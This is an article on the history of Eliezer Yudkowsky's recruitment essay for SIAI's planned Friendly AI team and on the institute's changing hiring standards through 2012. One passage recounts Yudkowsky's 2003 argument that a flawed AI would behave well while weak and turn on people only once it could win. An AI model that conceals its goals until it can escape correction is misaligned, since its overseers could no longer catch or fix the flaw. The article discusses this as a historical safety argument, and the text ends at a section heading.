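# "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer": Eliezer Yudkowsky's recruitment essay for Friendly AI

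## The Singularity Institute's plan to build a self-improving AI, 2000 to 2004

"So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, wrote in the early 2000s for people who hoped to join a programming team planned by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Yudkowsky co-founded the small nonprofit in 2000, and it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The team was to write the first AI able to improve itself past human ability, and to make it safe for humanity. The essay told applicants what temperament, skills and preparation this would take, and it set very high standards. The institute's plan for the AI helps explain those standards, and it had already changed a good deal by the time the institute went looking for programmers.

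### Seed AI and Friendly AI

A seed AI is a program that improves itself by rewriting its own source code, without human help. Yudkowsky coined the term, according to *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site he started in 2009. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a program "initially dumber than human" that redesigns itself to become more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. Each version is a slightly better AI designer than the one before, so it can find improvements that its predecessor would have missed. The programmers need to build a program that can take the first few steps by itself, but they don't need to know how to build a superhuman mind. They also need to get the starting conditions right, because every later version develops from them.

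Yudkowsky thought the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in game-playing and chip design. He also expected AI to be good at programming in particular, because it could have a "codic cortex", a region specialised for code. Humans have a visual cortex but no such region for code, so a human programmer works like a blind painter.

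Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI that reliably benefits humanity and keeps doing so as it improves itself. Keeping it beneficial is the hard part, because a program that can rewrite its code can presumably rewrite its goals too. Yudkowsky developed the idea in the book-length "Creating Friendly AI", which the institute released in June 2001. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the institute's Wikipedia article, the book stressed that an AI would have no complex tendencies except the ones that people painstakingly programmed into it. On this view, an AI would by default lack the arrogance and competitiveness that might make it rebel, but it would also lack empathy, so people could not assume it would be kind.

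### Why a private team, and why one attempt

*The Plan to Singularity* proposed creating the institute. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He expected nanotechnology to become capable of destroying humanity, and he wanted a superhuman mind to exist first, with enough power to prevent the catastrophe. He therefore aimed to finish the project by 2010, and preferably by 2005, though he said 2010 was not the most likely date.

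Yudkowsky originally planned to have volunteers, rather than a small team, develop the core architecture, which he called Aicore, as open-source software, the way volunteers had built Linux. He argued that a true mind was "too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding, and that a group working alone would use up its resources debugging a few simple algorithms. Under the plan, an industry would then grow around Aicore. Companies would use the AI as a behind-the-scenes tool to make software cheaper to write, and would contribute their improvements to the shared project. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, some of them in public relations.

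Version 1.0 of the plan came out on 1 January 2000, and by 1 September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of it obsolete, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. In a note at the head of the plan, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute no longer intended to develop in the open, that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that the technological sequence had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI "designed by a private research team". He attributed the changes to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in the design document "Coding a Transhuman AI 2", which suggested that the job might take fewer resources than he had thought.

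If a seed AI does most of the work of building the mature AI, then a few people with the right theory could beat an industry that lacked it. But this was a very large reversal to base on a design document, and Yudkowsky kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

The idea that the team might get only one attempt has a separate source, which is clear in a May 2003 argument between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin. They were discussing an AI whose goal would be human happiness, which experts in human behavior would train it to recognise in faces, voices and body language. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes Yudkowsky's objection that the AI could satisfy this goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky also argued that the AI would appear to work properly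 as long as it lacked the physical means to replace people or calculated that it would lose the fight.

If that is right, the programmers can't find the mistake by running the AI and watching it. A safe AI and a fatally flawed one behave alike while both are weak, and once their behavior differs it is too late to fix anything. The programmers therefore can't ship a version, see what breaks and patch it, as they would with ordinary software. The theory has to be right before anyone launches the AI. By 2004 the institute had a policy on this, which Emerson (2004) described in the first issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*. It would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proven that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

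The argument is weaker if an AI would take many years to go from harmless to unstoppable, because people would have a better chance of noticing the first bad signs and correcting them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in these debates, thought the disagreement resulted largely from different views of how fast the Singularity would develop. Hibbard recorded this in *SIAI critique*, a web page collecting the exchanges.

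Hibbard wanted government involved and, at the institute's request, drafted an enforceable regulation for safe AI. Yudkowsky had no faith in that approach. Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that democracy has "known bugs" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard read this as contempt for the democratic process and the general public. Yudkowsky had by then also given up on open-source volunteers and industry, so protecting humanity from a mistake depended almost entirely on the quality of the people recruited to the team.

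### The institute's theory and the Flare language

Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on a mailing list for Extropians, a transhumanist group. The *Yudkowsky* article gives the date as 22 July. Timelines gives 27 July, adds Sabine Atkins as a third founder, and quotes the institute's own "About" page in support, so the later date is probably the better one. The institute stated its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

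In its first two years, the Institute produced mostly theory. "General Intelligence and Seed AI" appeared in May 2001 and "Creating Friendly AI" a month later. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) followed in April 2002 and gave the most detailed account of how the AI might work. Yudkowsky followed the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides in treating general intelligence as a large system of interdependent, specialised processes. He sorted these into five levels, each built on the one below: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The last part of the paper covered the advantages an AI might have over evolved minds, above all the ability to improve itself recursively.

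The institute made one serious start on software, a new programming language called Flare. Yudkowsky had already included it in *The Plan to Singularity*, and on 23 July 2001 the institute launched it as an open-source project under Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare was an "annotative" language designed with the demands of seed AI in mind, and its features were inspired by Python, Java, C++, Lisp, Haskell and several other languages. According to the *Yudkowsky* article, the institute quietly shelved it less than a year later, having decided that inventing a language to tackle AI "just reflected an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem". Timelines puts the official cancellation in 2003. Both dates can be right if work stopped in 2002 and the announcement came later. A later copy of the Wikipedia article, *Singularity Institute* (2011), gives the milder explanation that the institute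 had shifted its attention to Friendly AI.

After Flare, the institute tentatively planned to use C++ or Java for full-scale programming, and the essay leaned toward Java. In May 2004 programming had still not begun. Emerson reported that the AI architecture, much expanded from the 2002 paper, was close to completion, but that "a great deal of work remains" on the theory of Friendliness. He now described "Creating Friendly AI" as an informal precursor to the formal theory that the institute wanted. That same month Yudkowsky wrote "Collective Volition", a new account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. The institute therefore began recruiting about a year before its preferred deadline of 2005, for a project that its own policy did not yet allow it to start.

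### Money, staff and the SL4 mailing list

The institute was tiny. In April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it had charitable status and could take tax-deductible donations. By late 2002 he was appealing for new donors to pay for his own research fellowship in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, which he signed "(Still a) Research Fellow". He listed building a Singularity movement and working out Friendly AI theory in advance as the two areas of real progress so far.

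The institute's second full-time employee, executive director Tyler Emerson, started only in March 2004. A month later Michael Anissimov, who had volunteered for two years, became part-time advocacy director. The donations listed in Emerson's bulletin for March and April 2004 total roughly $9,000, of which $7,000 came from one man, Edwin Evans. Five people gave monthly, three of them $10 each. The institute was also looking for major donors to match $10,000 in contributions, all of it for what Emerson called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The fundraiser that followed exceeded that target, bringing in $35,000 between July and October, but this was still too little to hire a team of exceptional programmers at market rates, so anyone who joined would need reasons other than pay.

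People of that kind were mostly on SL4, a mailing list started in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", and the list covered superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival. Outsiders were also sent there. In April 2001, Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal* pointed a newcomer to the list for the debate about an open-source seed AI. Emerson had posted to SL4 before the institute hired him. In September 2003, his *The World's First Singularity Conference* offered SL4 readers $50 off the registration fee for a conference at Stanford. The list also had a wiki, a set of web pages that its members could edit.

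Yudkowsky was using SL4 to look for programmers at least a year before the bulletin. On 30 April 2003 he wrote on the list that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". The institute filled the executive director position first. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality.

### When the essay appeared

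The firmest date for the essay is 18 May 2004, when it was already online and serving as a job description. In his bulletin to SL4 that day, Emerson announced that the institute was close enough to building Friendly AI to begin forming its development team. The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and the institute wanted "Singularitarians", people committed to bringing about the Singularity, with expertise in software engineering and cognitive science. Those who qualified might be able to start at once, part-time or full-time. Emerson asked anyone interested to read the "Team member requirements" first, which linked to a page on the SL4 wiki named SoYouWantToBeASeedAIProgrammer.

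The *Yudkowsky* article gives a different title and a slightly later date. According to its chronology, on 1 June 2004 the institute announced Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, as an Associate Researcher, its second official researcher after Yudkowsky. At the same time it released "Becoming a Seed AI Programmer", which the article describes as "a sort of job-description document" meant to attract members for the development team. Wilson was probably the other confirmed member whom Emerson counted but did not name. A Michael Wilson also donated $200 that spring. Wilson was active on SL4 that autumn. In 2005, on a separate list for would-be seed AI programmers, he doubted the value of a large implementation team, as quoted by corwin (2005) in *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*.

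A LessWrong reader who defended the essay's interest in Java years afterwards gave a third date, about 2002. The reply, evidently from Yudkowsky, began with "Yup" and explained the choice of language. That is some support for 2002, but he may have been agreeing only about Java. A wiki page could easily have existed long before the institute linked to it.

Other records from the period do little to date the essay. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, didn't include it among the new pages he listed that October, but he was listing highlights of the institute's own website and had little reason to mention a page on the SL4 wiki. His April 2003 message is slightly more suggestive. It proposed a book as the way to attract brilliant programmers, and if it didn't mention the essay, that omission would be odd had he already written the essay for them. Timelines has no entry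 for the essay in any of these years, and none for Wilson's appointment. Together, these records slightly favor a date between the spring of 2003 and May 2004, but they don't rule out 2002.

It is also uncertain whether the two titles belong to one document. The simplest explanation is that the institute put the wiki essay, perhaps revised, on its own site under a shorter name when it announced Wilson, since the purpose was the same and the dates are two weeks apart. But the shorter title could also belong to a separate, more formal job description written to go with the essay.

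## What the essay asks of a programmer

*Yudkowsky and MIRI*, a 2017 blog post, dates the essay to 2003 and quotes three passages from it. Readers on LessWrong later described other parts from memory. This section relies on those quotations and recollections rather than the full text, so it covers only part of what Yudkowsky asked for. These sources show that he wanted at least two kinds of programmer and set a much higher standard for one than for the other.

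### The places for "nongeniuses"

The easier jobs were tasks that the team could separate from the deep problems of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that "any decent True Hacker", meaning a gifted and devoted programmer, should be able to understand such a task and do it. The number of these "slots for nongeniuses" might be limited, depending on how many such tasks there were, and he expected the competition for them to be very tight. The main requirements were programming ability, experience and "sustained reliable output". Some basic cognitive science might also help.

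Apart from the cognitive science, a good software company would have asked for much the same. A lower standard for these jobs also fits Yudkowsky's argument about having only one attempt, since ordinary tests will often reveal a mistake in a self-contained piece of software. But someone has to decide which pieces are self-contained, and that takes a good understanding of the whole design.

The same passage contains the line "We will probably, but not definitely, end up working in Java", written after the institute had given up on its own language, Flare. One LessWrong reader remembered the line as coming after several pages on how extraordinary the programmers would need to be. Another said that Yudkowsky mentioned Java twice, so he may have made a second remark elsewhere in the essay. In the quoted passage, the line seems meant to tell people competing for the easier jobs which language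 to practise.

### The standard for the core team

The evidence on the harder jobs is thinner. According to the reader who remembered the several pages, the very best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. That reader disliked the essay and was paraphrasing it years later, so Yudkowsky may have put it less strongly. Another reader came away thinking that only people with an absurdly high IQ should try to help, but doubted that the essay mentioned IQ at all. A third always thought of Reid Barton, who won four gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but added that he was probably well above the minimum Yudkowsky had in mind. If the essay gave a definite threshold, these readers didn't remember it.

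Yudkowsky did not count a doctorate in AI as a qualification. He was "tempted to say" that one would be "negatively useful", but he would not hold "reckless youth" against anybody, so a doctorate didn't permanently disqualify an applicant. The remark is partly a joke, and the quoted passage gives no reason for it. A likely reason is that he thought the knowledge needed for Friendly AI was scattered across many fields, such as decision theory, probability theory and evolutionary psychology, and that no curriculum brought it together. That would explain why a doctorate in AI wasn't enough, but not why it would do harm, unless the training also taught habits that were hard to unlearn.

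He also expected recruits to understand the moral stakes before they arrived. He wrote that much of the essay would be obvious to "anyone with a sharp sense of Singularity ethics", and that the people he eventually hired would not need to read all of it, because "a hint was enough". He described the stakes more fully in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, a later essay about people who try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think about any subject as humans can. There he wrote that the consequences would last at least until the stars burned out. He thought most people who announced AGI projects fell short of what the work required and did not even seem to aspire to it.

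Yudkowsky said he wrote much of the essay "for the express purpose of scaring people away", though he added that it was true to the best of his knowledge. This approach is defensible if one bad designer could ruin the only attempt, because keeping that person out would then be worth turning away many good applicants.

Scaring applicants away helps only if the unsuitable ones leave. Applicants had to judge their own ability before they made contact, and a careful person with doubts would probably be more likely to give up than an overconfident one. That is a serious flaw for this project, because overconfidence about an untested design was one of its main risks.

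### A strong professional programmer in 2004

A programmer who has spent ten years writing large, reliable systems, the last five in Java, would meet all the main requirements for one of the easier jobs and already know the likely language. Never having studied AI or cognitive science would not rule this person out, since the job doesn't require an AI degree and a motivated adult can learn the basics of cognitive science from books. Getting a place would then depend on who else applies and how many places the team has, a number the quoted passages don't give.

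A programmer could study the relevant sciences for several years and still not qualify for the core team. If the reader's paraphrase is roughly right, even being among the best in the world at the job might not be enough, and study can't be relied on to make up the difference. The ethical requirement is odder, because Yudkowsky expected the people he hired to have worked out most of the reasons a self-improving AI might be dangerous from a hint. A programmer who learned them from his essay could come to take the danger seriously, but by his description had probably already failed.

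A programmer who got neither kind of job could still give money. One LessWrong reader remembered the essay offering people who weren't geniuses only two options, donating or competing for the "nongenius" places. If that is right, Yudkowsky left out other work that the institute already relied on. Its volunteers had a coordinator from 2002, and according to the *Yudkowsky* article, a volunteer named Anissimov gave a talk when the institute appeared at a transhumanist conference at Yale in 2003.

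## Recruitment and readers' reactions, 2004 to 2010

There is no clear case of the institute hiring a programmer because of the essay. Michael Wilson comes closest, but he had probably joined the team before the institute's May 2004 bulletin referred would-be developers to the essay. He may still have read it earlier on the SL4 wiki. Emerson, who wrote the bulletin, called the search for developers "a top priority" and said the institute wanted "nothing less than the core team to fulfill our mission".

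By September 2005, people who wanted the job had a mailing list called "seedaiwannabees". The name looks like a self-mocking reference to the essay's title, though it could just refer to seed AI. It's unclear how many people were on the list. The one discussion known to have reached SL4 involved Wilson and "some few others". Wilson doubted that a large team would be much use, which was awkward for anyone hoping to join a team.

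### One designer or several

Wilson's argument survives because Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, quoted it on SL4 to disagree with it. Wilson expected a single theorist to solve the problem, though one who built on earlier work and paid close attention to "the past failures of geniuses and fools alike". In most large software projects, a programmer can use a colleague's component while knowing only what goes in and what comes out. Wilson thought AGI "just doesn't modularise well", so everyone would need to understand the whole design, which was very hard to do and even harder to explain. He had tried designing an AGI with other people and found that collaboration didn't work for anything nontrivial, at least while the field was so young. He would not be surprised if the first AGI came from "one mad genius", perhaps with a team of implementers who followed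 instructions and designed the support systems.

Those implementers sound much like the programmers the essay wanted for its easier jobs. But Wilson's view implied little need for a core team, and if he was right, the institute may already have had the only theorist it needed.

Corwin called this "a theory without any evidence". He couldn't think of anyone who had supplied both the innovative theory and the complex final design for a nontrivial part of the modern world. He argued that even at Google, which looked like a simple idea from two graduate students, the founders had not designed the cluster of computers it ran on, the file system that held its database, or MapReduce, the software behind its fast responses. They may have seen the need for these systems, which then shaped the company in ways they hadn't planned. Corwin accepted that AI needed more central planning than most software,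 and he didn't think it took a whole research center. But he thought several people would have to do significant work on the core, because one person was "simply too prone to conceptual mistakes and self induced theory blocks".

Google is a weaker example than it looks because it could launch early, find out what broke and hire people to fix it. The institute did not expect to have that chance. Corwin's point about conceptual mistakes is harder to answer, and it gets stronger if there is only one attempt. If testing can't reveal a fatal flaw, someone who understands the design about as well as the designer does has to find it on paper. Wilson's experience suggests that such people are very hard to find or train, but the project would still need them. The essay therefore had to attract at least a few people good enough to tell Yudkowsky he was wrong, and losing even one of them would have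 hurt the project.

### The call for Visiting Fellows

Over the next few years, Yudkowsky wrote about rationality on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, and worked on a book. He did this partly to recruit "a more substantial team" for Friendly AI research, according to a commenter in *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor...*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion about the institute. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of that research, with some help from Marcello Herreshoff. Someone replied that the blogging had apparently not produced "even a single full-time FAI researcher", although a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research because of it.

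The blogging gave the institute a community of interested readers, and in 2009 its Visiting Fellows program began bringing in volunteers to live and work with staff for between a week and three months. Fifteen LessWrong readers spent part of that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, California. Late in the year the institute started accepting fellows on a rolling basis. Anna Salamon's invitation, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), offered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other pay. Thomas McCabe, probably the "Tommy McCabe" whom Emerson had thanked as a volunteer in 2004, reposted the call to SL4.

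Salamon required fellows to be able to get things done, seriously aspire to rationality, and care passionately about reducing existential risk. She also listed fourteen optional traits, including "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", management experience, extraversion, a legal background and skill at web design. The last was "cognitive diversity", which meant differing from the typical LessWrong reader in a way that might help the institute notice something it was missing. The projects included academic papers on AI risk, a forecasting website, improvements to the LessWrong wiki, and "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". Fellows would not be programming a seed AI, and Salamon specified that the software projects she had in mind were "non-AI".

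She also wrote that "more than one brilliant, capable person" had failed to contact the institute because they weren't sure they were "good enough", and that "that kind of timidity destroys the world, by failing to save it." She encouraged such people to email anyway and let the institute be the one to say no, since an extra application took little time to glance at and missing a capable applicant would be a serious loss.

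Readers brought up the essay in the comments on Salamon's post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, which had not mentioned it. One commenter said that the essay, or something like it, had "smacked of 'only the cool kids can play with us'", but that Yudkowsky probably had a reason for the tone, since he constantly ran into people who thought they could easily solve Friendly AI. Another said that the essay had discouraged them from thinking they could be useful to the institute, but that other people had since given them more hope and they had applied that day.

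Two more at least partly blamed the essay for a similar impression, apparently that the institute had no use for anyone except donors and elite programmers. One of them said that almost everyone they had discussed it with outside the institute had shared the misconception.

The next invitation, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, came out in May 2010. It told readers "Don't be intimidated" and advised them to "Err on the side of sending in an application". Several people replied just to say that they had sent an email, and other readers voted their comments up. One commenter supposed this was meant to encourage people who feared they weren't good enough. The program ended less than a year later. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the institute in February 2011, the fellowships were due to finish at the end of March, and the institute planned to run a "Rationality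 Bootcamp" that summer.

### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky answered the complaints in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*. He wrote that the essay's standard was for people who wanted to be "on the Final Programming Team of the End of the World" and did not apply to working for the institute "in any capacity whatsoever". He added that mentioning something like the International Mathematical Olympiad would help get his attention if people wrote to him rather than to Salamon. He was certain the essay needed updating but hadn't looked at it in a long while. He also said that Salamon and some of her colleagues were "more effective cooperators than I am" and could work with a much wider range of people than he could.

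The last remark suggests that the essay's standard may have reflected Yudkowsky's own limits as a colleague as well as the demands of the work. An applicant could not have known how much each contributed.

The 2004 bulletin that linked to the essay also included a call for graphic designers, writers and promoters for a website campaign timed to the film *I, Robot*. Anyone who read the whole bulletin could see that there was work for people who weren't elite programmers, but someone who followed a link to the essay five years later would have missed that call.

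Other commenters had found the line about Java odd. One compared it to seriously announcing that the builders of a time machine would buy their parts at Target, an American discount chain. Yudkowsky explained that he had expected to start coding within a few years (to which he now added "HAH!") and had wanted a language that was reasonably fast, could spread its work over many processors, and ran in a tight "sandbox", an environment that keeps a program from interfering with the rest of the computer. He also wanted one in which large companies had already found most of the bugs, and above all he wanted to avoid C++. Better-designed languages existed, but they lacked the corporate backing. Goertzel, who was trying to scale up a large AI program at the time, had said that Lisp would be far too slow.

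One commenter replied that a team of geniuses could write its own language while waiting for the theory. Another objected that this would waste effort and cut the project off from other developers. Someone joked that cutting yourself off from "other, inferior developers" was half the benefit. The institute had already tried to build its own language, Flare, and given up.

By 2009 Yudkowsky thought the choice of programming language hardly mattered. He said that anyone who could write an AI at all could write the code parts in C, because "AI is not a coding problem". In another comment, evidently also his, he still expected some complicated algorithms that would have to run fast, and he thought the AI would need to prove things about its own code. But he thought most of what the humans contributed would not be low-level code. If so, the essay's outdated choice of language was a smaller problem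 than its focus on recruiting exceptional programmers, since Yudkowsky no longer thought programming was the hard part.

Around the same time, someone on LessWrong asked Yudkowsky why he was recruiting from a site full of amateurs rather than from companies like Google and Intel. He replied that those companies were not nearly "high-end enough". He wanted olympiad winners and other superstars, young and old, with as much variety as he could fit into a very small group. The professional skills he needed didn't exist yet, so he looked for talent and speed of learning. He thought it was impossible to write a job advertisement for these qualities, although the institute had used his essay as one.

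Olympiad results also have weaknesses as a test. A doctoral student who had met many gifted people at the programming olympiad answered that skill at small problems doesn't necessarily carry over to research, which also requires judging which direction will be most fruitful. Under the 2010 invitation, which also listed winning math competitions as an advantage, someone who had taught high school students similarly complained that students who were good at competitions and not much else often tackled only problems they were confident they could solve. That habit would be a drawback in work on Friendly AI, a problem nobody knew how to solve.

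Yudkowsky commented on the essay again in 2017, when *Yudkowsky and MIRI* asked whether he would retract it or saw it as a scientist might see an old paper, as something he wouldn't say now because the science had moved on. He skimmed it and said his view was closer to the scientist's.

### Whether scaring people away worked

Yudkowsky had written much of the essay to scare people away, and a bad designer on the core team could have been disastrous. But unsuitable applicants could do damage only if the institute hired them, so it could have followed Salamon's advice to do the rejecting itself without lowering its standard. Scaring people away first made sense only if reviewing applications took a lot of work, or if the institute couldn't tell good applicants from bad ones.

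Reviewing applications may have been a burden in 2004, when only Yudkowsky was in a good position to judge an AI theorist. The burden was smaller by 2009. At one point Salamon had received 19 emails in response to her post, and she fell behind on replies, but a small staff could handle that many.

If the institute couldn't judge applicants well, it would have had to rely on their judgment of themselves. The essay would then have improved the pool only if it deterred a larger share of unsuitable people than of capable ones. Deterring the same share of each would just have made the pool smaller. The institute most needed to deter overconfident people. Nobody in the 2009 discussion described the essay deterring such a person, though few people would be likely to announce that it had deterred them.

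The evidence that the essay put off capable people is also thin. It consists of a few comments under a post that invited readers to admit their doubts, and one commenter was partly speaking for other people. But the comments could understate the problem, since anyone the essay had put off for good would have had little reason to read the post. None of the commenters claimed to be good enough for the core team, so their reports mainly suggest that the essay discouraged people from doing the institute's other work.

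Some people with similar doubts proved able to do that work. A software developer from Sweden had worried about not being "anywhere near talented enough" for the 2009 summer program, then spent five weeks there helping with a conference website, a forecasting tool and several papers. The developer's biggest regret was having waited so long to get in touch. Neither the developer nor another former intern with similar worries blamed the essay, so part of the timidity that Salamon described probably had other causes. The essay still added to the problem needlessly. Without lowering his standard, Yudkowsky could have added a note at the top saying that it applied only to the core team and telling everyone else whom to contact.

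A note would not have helped with readers who doubted Yudkowsky rather than themselves. *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong post about his public statements in general, argues that his claims about himself made some people less likely to work on existential risk, because they were strongly inclined to distrust anyone who seemed to claim too much status. The essay could provoke the same reaction. A machine learning researcher quoted in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* said it was clearly the work of a crank, and that post's author at first took it for a parody. The researcher already had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky, so the essay may only have confirmed it. Even so, Salamon, who could reassure a nervous applicant by email, had no comparable way to win back an expert who had stopped taking the institute seriously.

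## What became of the elite programming team, 2011 to 2026

In February 2011, seven years after it started recruiting its core team, the institute still didn't have one. Its staff told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell in an interview that they were laying the groundwork for it. The institute's whole budget was about $500,000, and they thought that a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year once the theory and the people were ready.

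Karnofsky accepted much of the argument about the danger of AI but doubted that the institute had the right people. He thought that if they had rare insights, they should be able to use some of them to produce something that impressed outsiders, perhaps in a harmless area such as speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous. That may be true, but a team that had discovered nothing could give the same reason for not publishing.

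### From programmers to mathematicians

By this time the institute wanted mathematicians more than programmers. Yudkowsky had said in 2009 that AI was not a coding problem. In 2011 he told the mathematician John Baez that he planned to spend at least a year studying mathematics, and gave "a sense of inadequacy" as his reason.

He was trying to work out how an AI could rewrite itself and still keep its goals. There is an informal argument that it would want to keep them. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die, and an AI should refuse to change its goals for the same reason.

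The formal version runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem applies to any proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So a consistent AI can't prove in general that its own proofs are trustworthy, and it has no obvious grounds for trusting a successor that reasons in the same way. Excellent programming skills would not bring a team any closer to solving this problem.

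Yudkowsky guessed that 95% of the difficulty would be in figuring out which theorem was true and worth proving, and he thought he was good at that. He was worse at the proofs, and had seen Marcello Herreshoff, who had trained for math competitions, prove in 30 seconds something that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour. But sometimes Yudkowsky would look at the end of one of Herreshoff's long derivations and say it was wrong, and he was right maybe half the time. Their complementary strengths are some evidence for Corwin's side of the 2005 argument about lone designers.

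In December 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, published *So You Want to Save the World* (2011). The title resembles the essay's, possibly by coincidence, since "So you want to" is a common formula. Muehlhauser wrote that the world "must be saved by mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers". He told most readers to donate, and said they could do more good as a "philanthropic banker" than as a researcher. For capable researchers, he listed many open problems about AI architectures, AI goals and strategy. One was how to extract a consistent set of goals from human beings, whose preferences contradict each other. Another was how an AI could keep its goals when it replaced its whole picture of the world, since the things it cared about might not appear in the new one.

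As one LessWrong reader remembered it, the essay had also told most people to donate. The list of problems was still an improvement, because readers could try one and find out whether they were any good. But Muehlhauser said that many of the problems had no precise mathematical statement yet, and that finding one was part of the work, so it could be hard to tell whether an answer was right.

### How much talent would be enough

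In the 2011 LessWrong discussion of the institute's lack of rigor, a commenter who was evidently Carl Shulman, who worked at the institute, also assessed what team it could get. He was fairly confident that with abundant funding it could gradually assemble "pretty competent researchers" from people he already knew, some with doctorates from the top programs or contest results that perhaps one person in 100,000 could match.

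He was less confident about getting a large share of the world's best talent. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had 21 scientists who had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. AI attracted a much smaller share of scientific talent than nuclear weapons had, so a small team could stand out more easily, but the institute still had a long way to go.

Another commenter, evidently the cryptographer Wei Dai, asked how talented a team would have to be before its attempt did more good than harm. Shulman doubted that scientific talent was the right measure, because it makes people more likely to succeed at building a dangerous AI as well as a safe one. He cared more about the team's motives, their rationality and whether they would abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe. Dai feared that a team might prove its design safe with a flawed proof or a wrong definition of "safe". He said this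 happened a lot in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to do such proofs.

Dai's worry is more serious for a project that gets only one attempt, because a careful team will stop if it knows it has no proof, but has no reason to stop if everyone on it believes a flawed proof.

### "Superhero mathematicians"

Muehlhauser set out the new standard in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* in June 2012. He wanted people with mathematical ability "probably at the IMO [International Mathematical Olympiad] medal-winning level". They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and so committed to reducing AI risk that they wouldn't leave for a hedge fund or Google and take dangerous knowledge with them. He called such people "superhero mathematicians" and thought the number of them on Earth might be very close to zero.

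A commenter estimated that focusing on olympiad medalists would give the institute fewer than 500 candidates a year. If one in five met each of the other five requirements, and the requirements were independent, the institute would find about one suitable person every six years. The true figures are unknown, and plenty of people have the ability without the medal, but six demanding requirements would leave very few candidates in almost any pool.

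Muehlhauser's solution was to make superheroes. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest of the six to change, so the institute would find people who had it, teach them about rationality and AI risk, see who became committed, and try out the best for three months. The essay had expected the right people to need only a hint, but Muehlhauser was willing to teach them, and the institute would learn much more from a three-month trial than from an applicant's opinion of their own ability. He didn't think it obvious that the institute should host the final team, but he argued that finding such people would be useful either way.

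In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the institute was targeting young people because they were more open to radical ideas, less tied to careers and better at inventing new mathematics. One of its best recruiting tools was Yudkowsky's fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which was surprisingly popular in mathematics and computer science departments. The institute was also planning SPARC, a summer program on rationality for mathematically gifted high school students, which would cost roughly $30,000 and include no classes on existential risk.

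A 20-year-old mathematics student asked under the post how to find out whether they could become a researcher. Muehlhauser thanked them and gave an email address. His reply was much friendlier than the essay, but another commenter thought he was still dismissing people too quickly and pointed out that professors don't tell students they are too stupid to help.

The olympiad standard started a long argument. One commenter, who had won a medal at an international science olympiad after handing in the first round's homework incomplete, asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" Two of the commenter's teammates had said they were now studying medicine "to make money". Someone else observed that it helps to have a middle-class family and a parent or teacher who spots the talent early. A gold medalist said they had made no significant use of mathematics since university.

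Muehlhauser replied that he had asked for people at the medal-winning level, which didn't require an actual medal. He asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of raw ability. A commenter suggested original research, but others pointed out that few teenagers get to do any, and that it's hard to know how much of the work was their adviser's. The best defense of contests came from a medalist, evidently Paul Christiano, then a research associate of the institute. He thought contests missed most people of comparable ability but produced fewer false positives than almost any other measure available before a research career began.

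That seems right. Contests are a decent way to find gifted teenagers, and the institute was partly looking for teenagers. But a medal covers only one of Muehlhauser's six requirements, the one that's easiest to check.

One commenter, again evidently Dai, noticed that the plan seemed to call for one philosopher like Yudkowsky and a group of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. Dai thought that if the institute couldn't recruit a second such philosopher, that was reason enough not to build the team. Corwin had made much the same objection to Wilson seven years earlier, and the institute still had no answer.

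### Yudkowsky's later view of geniuses

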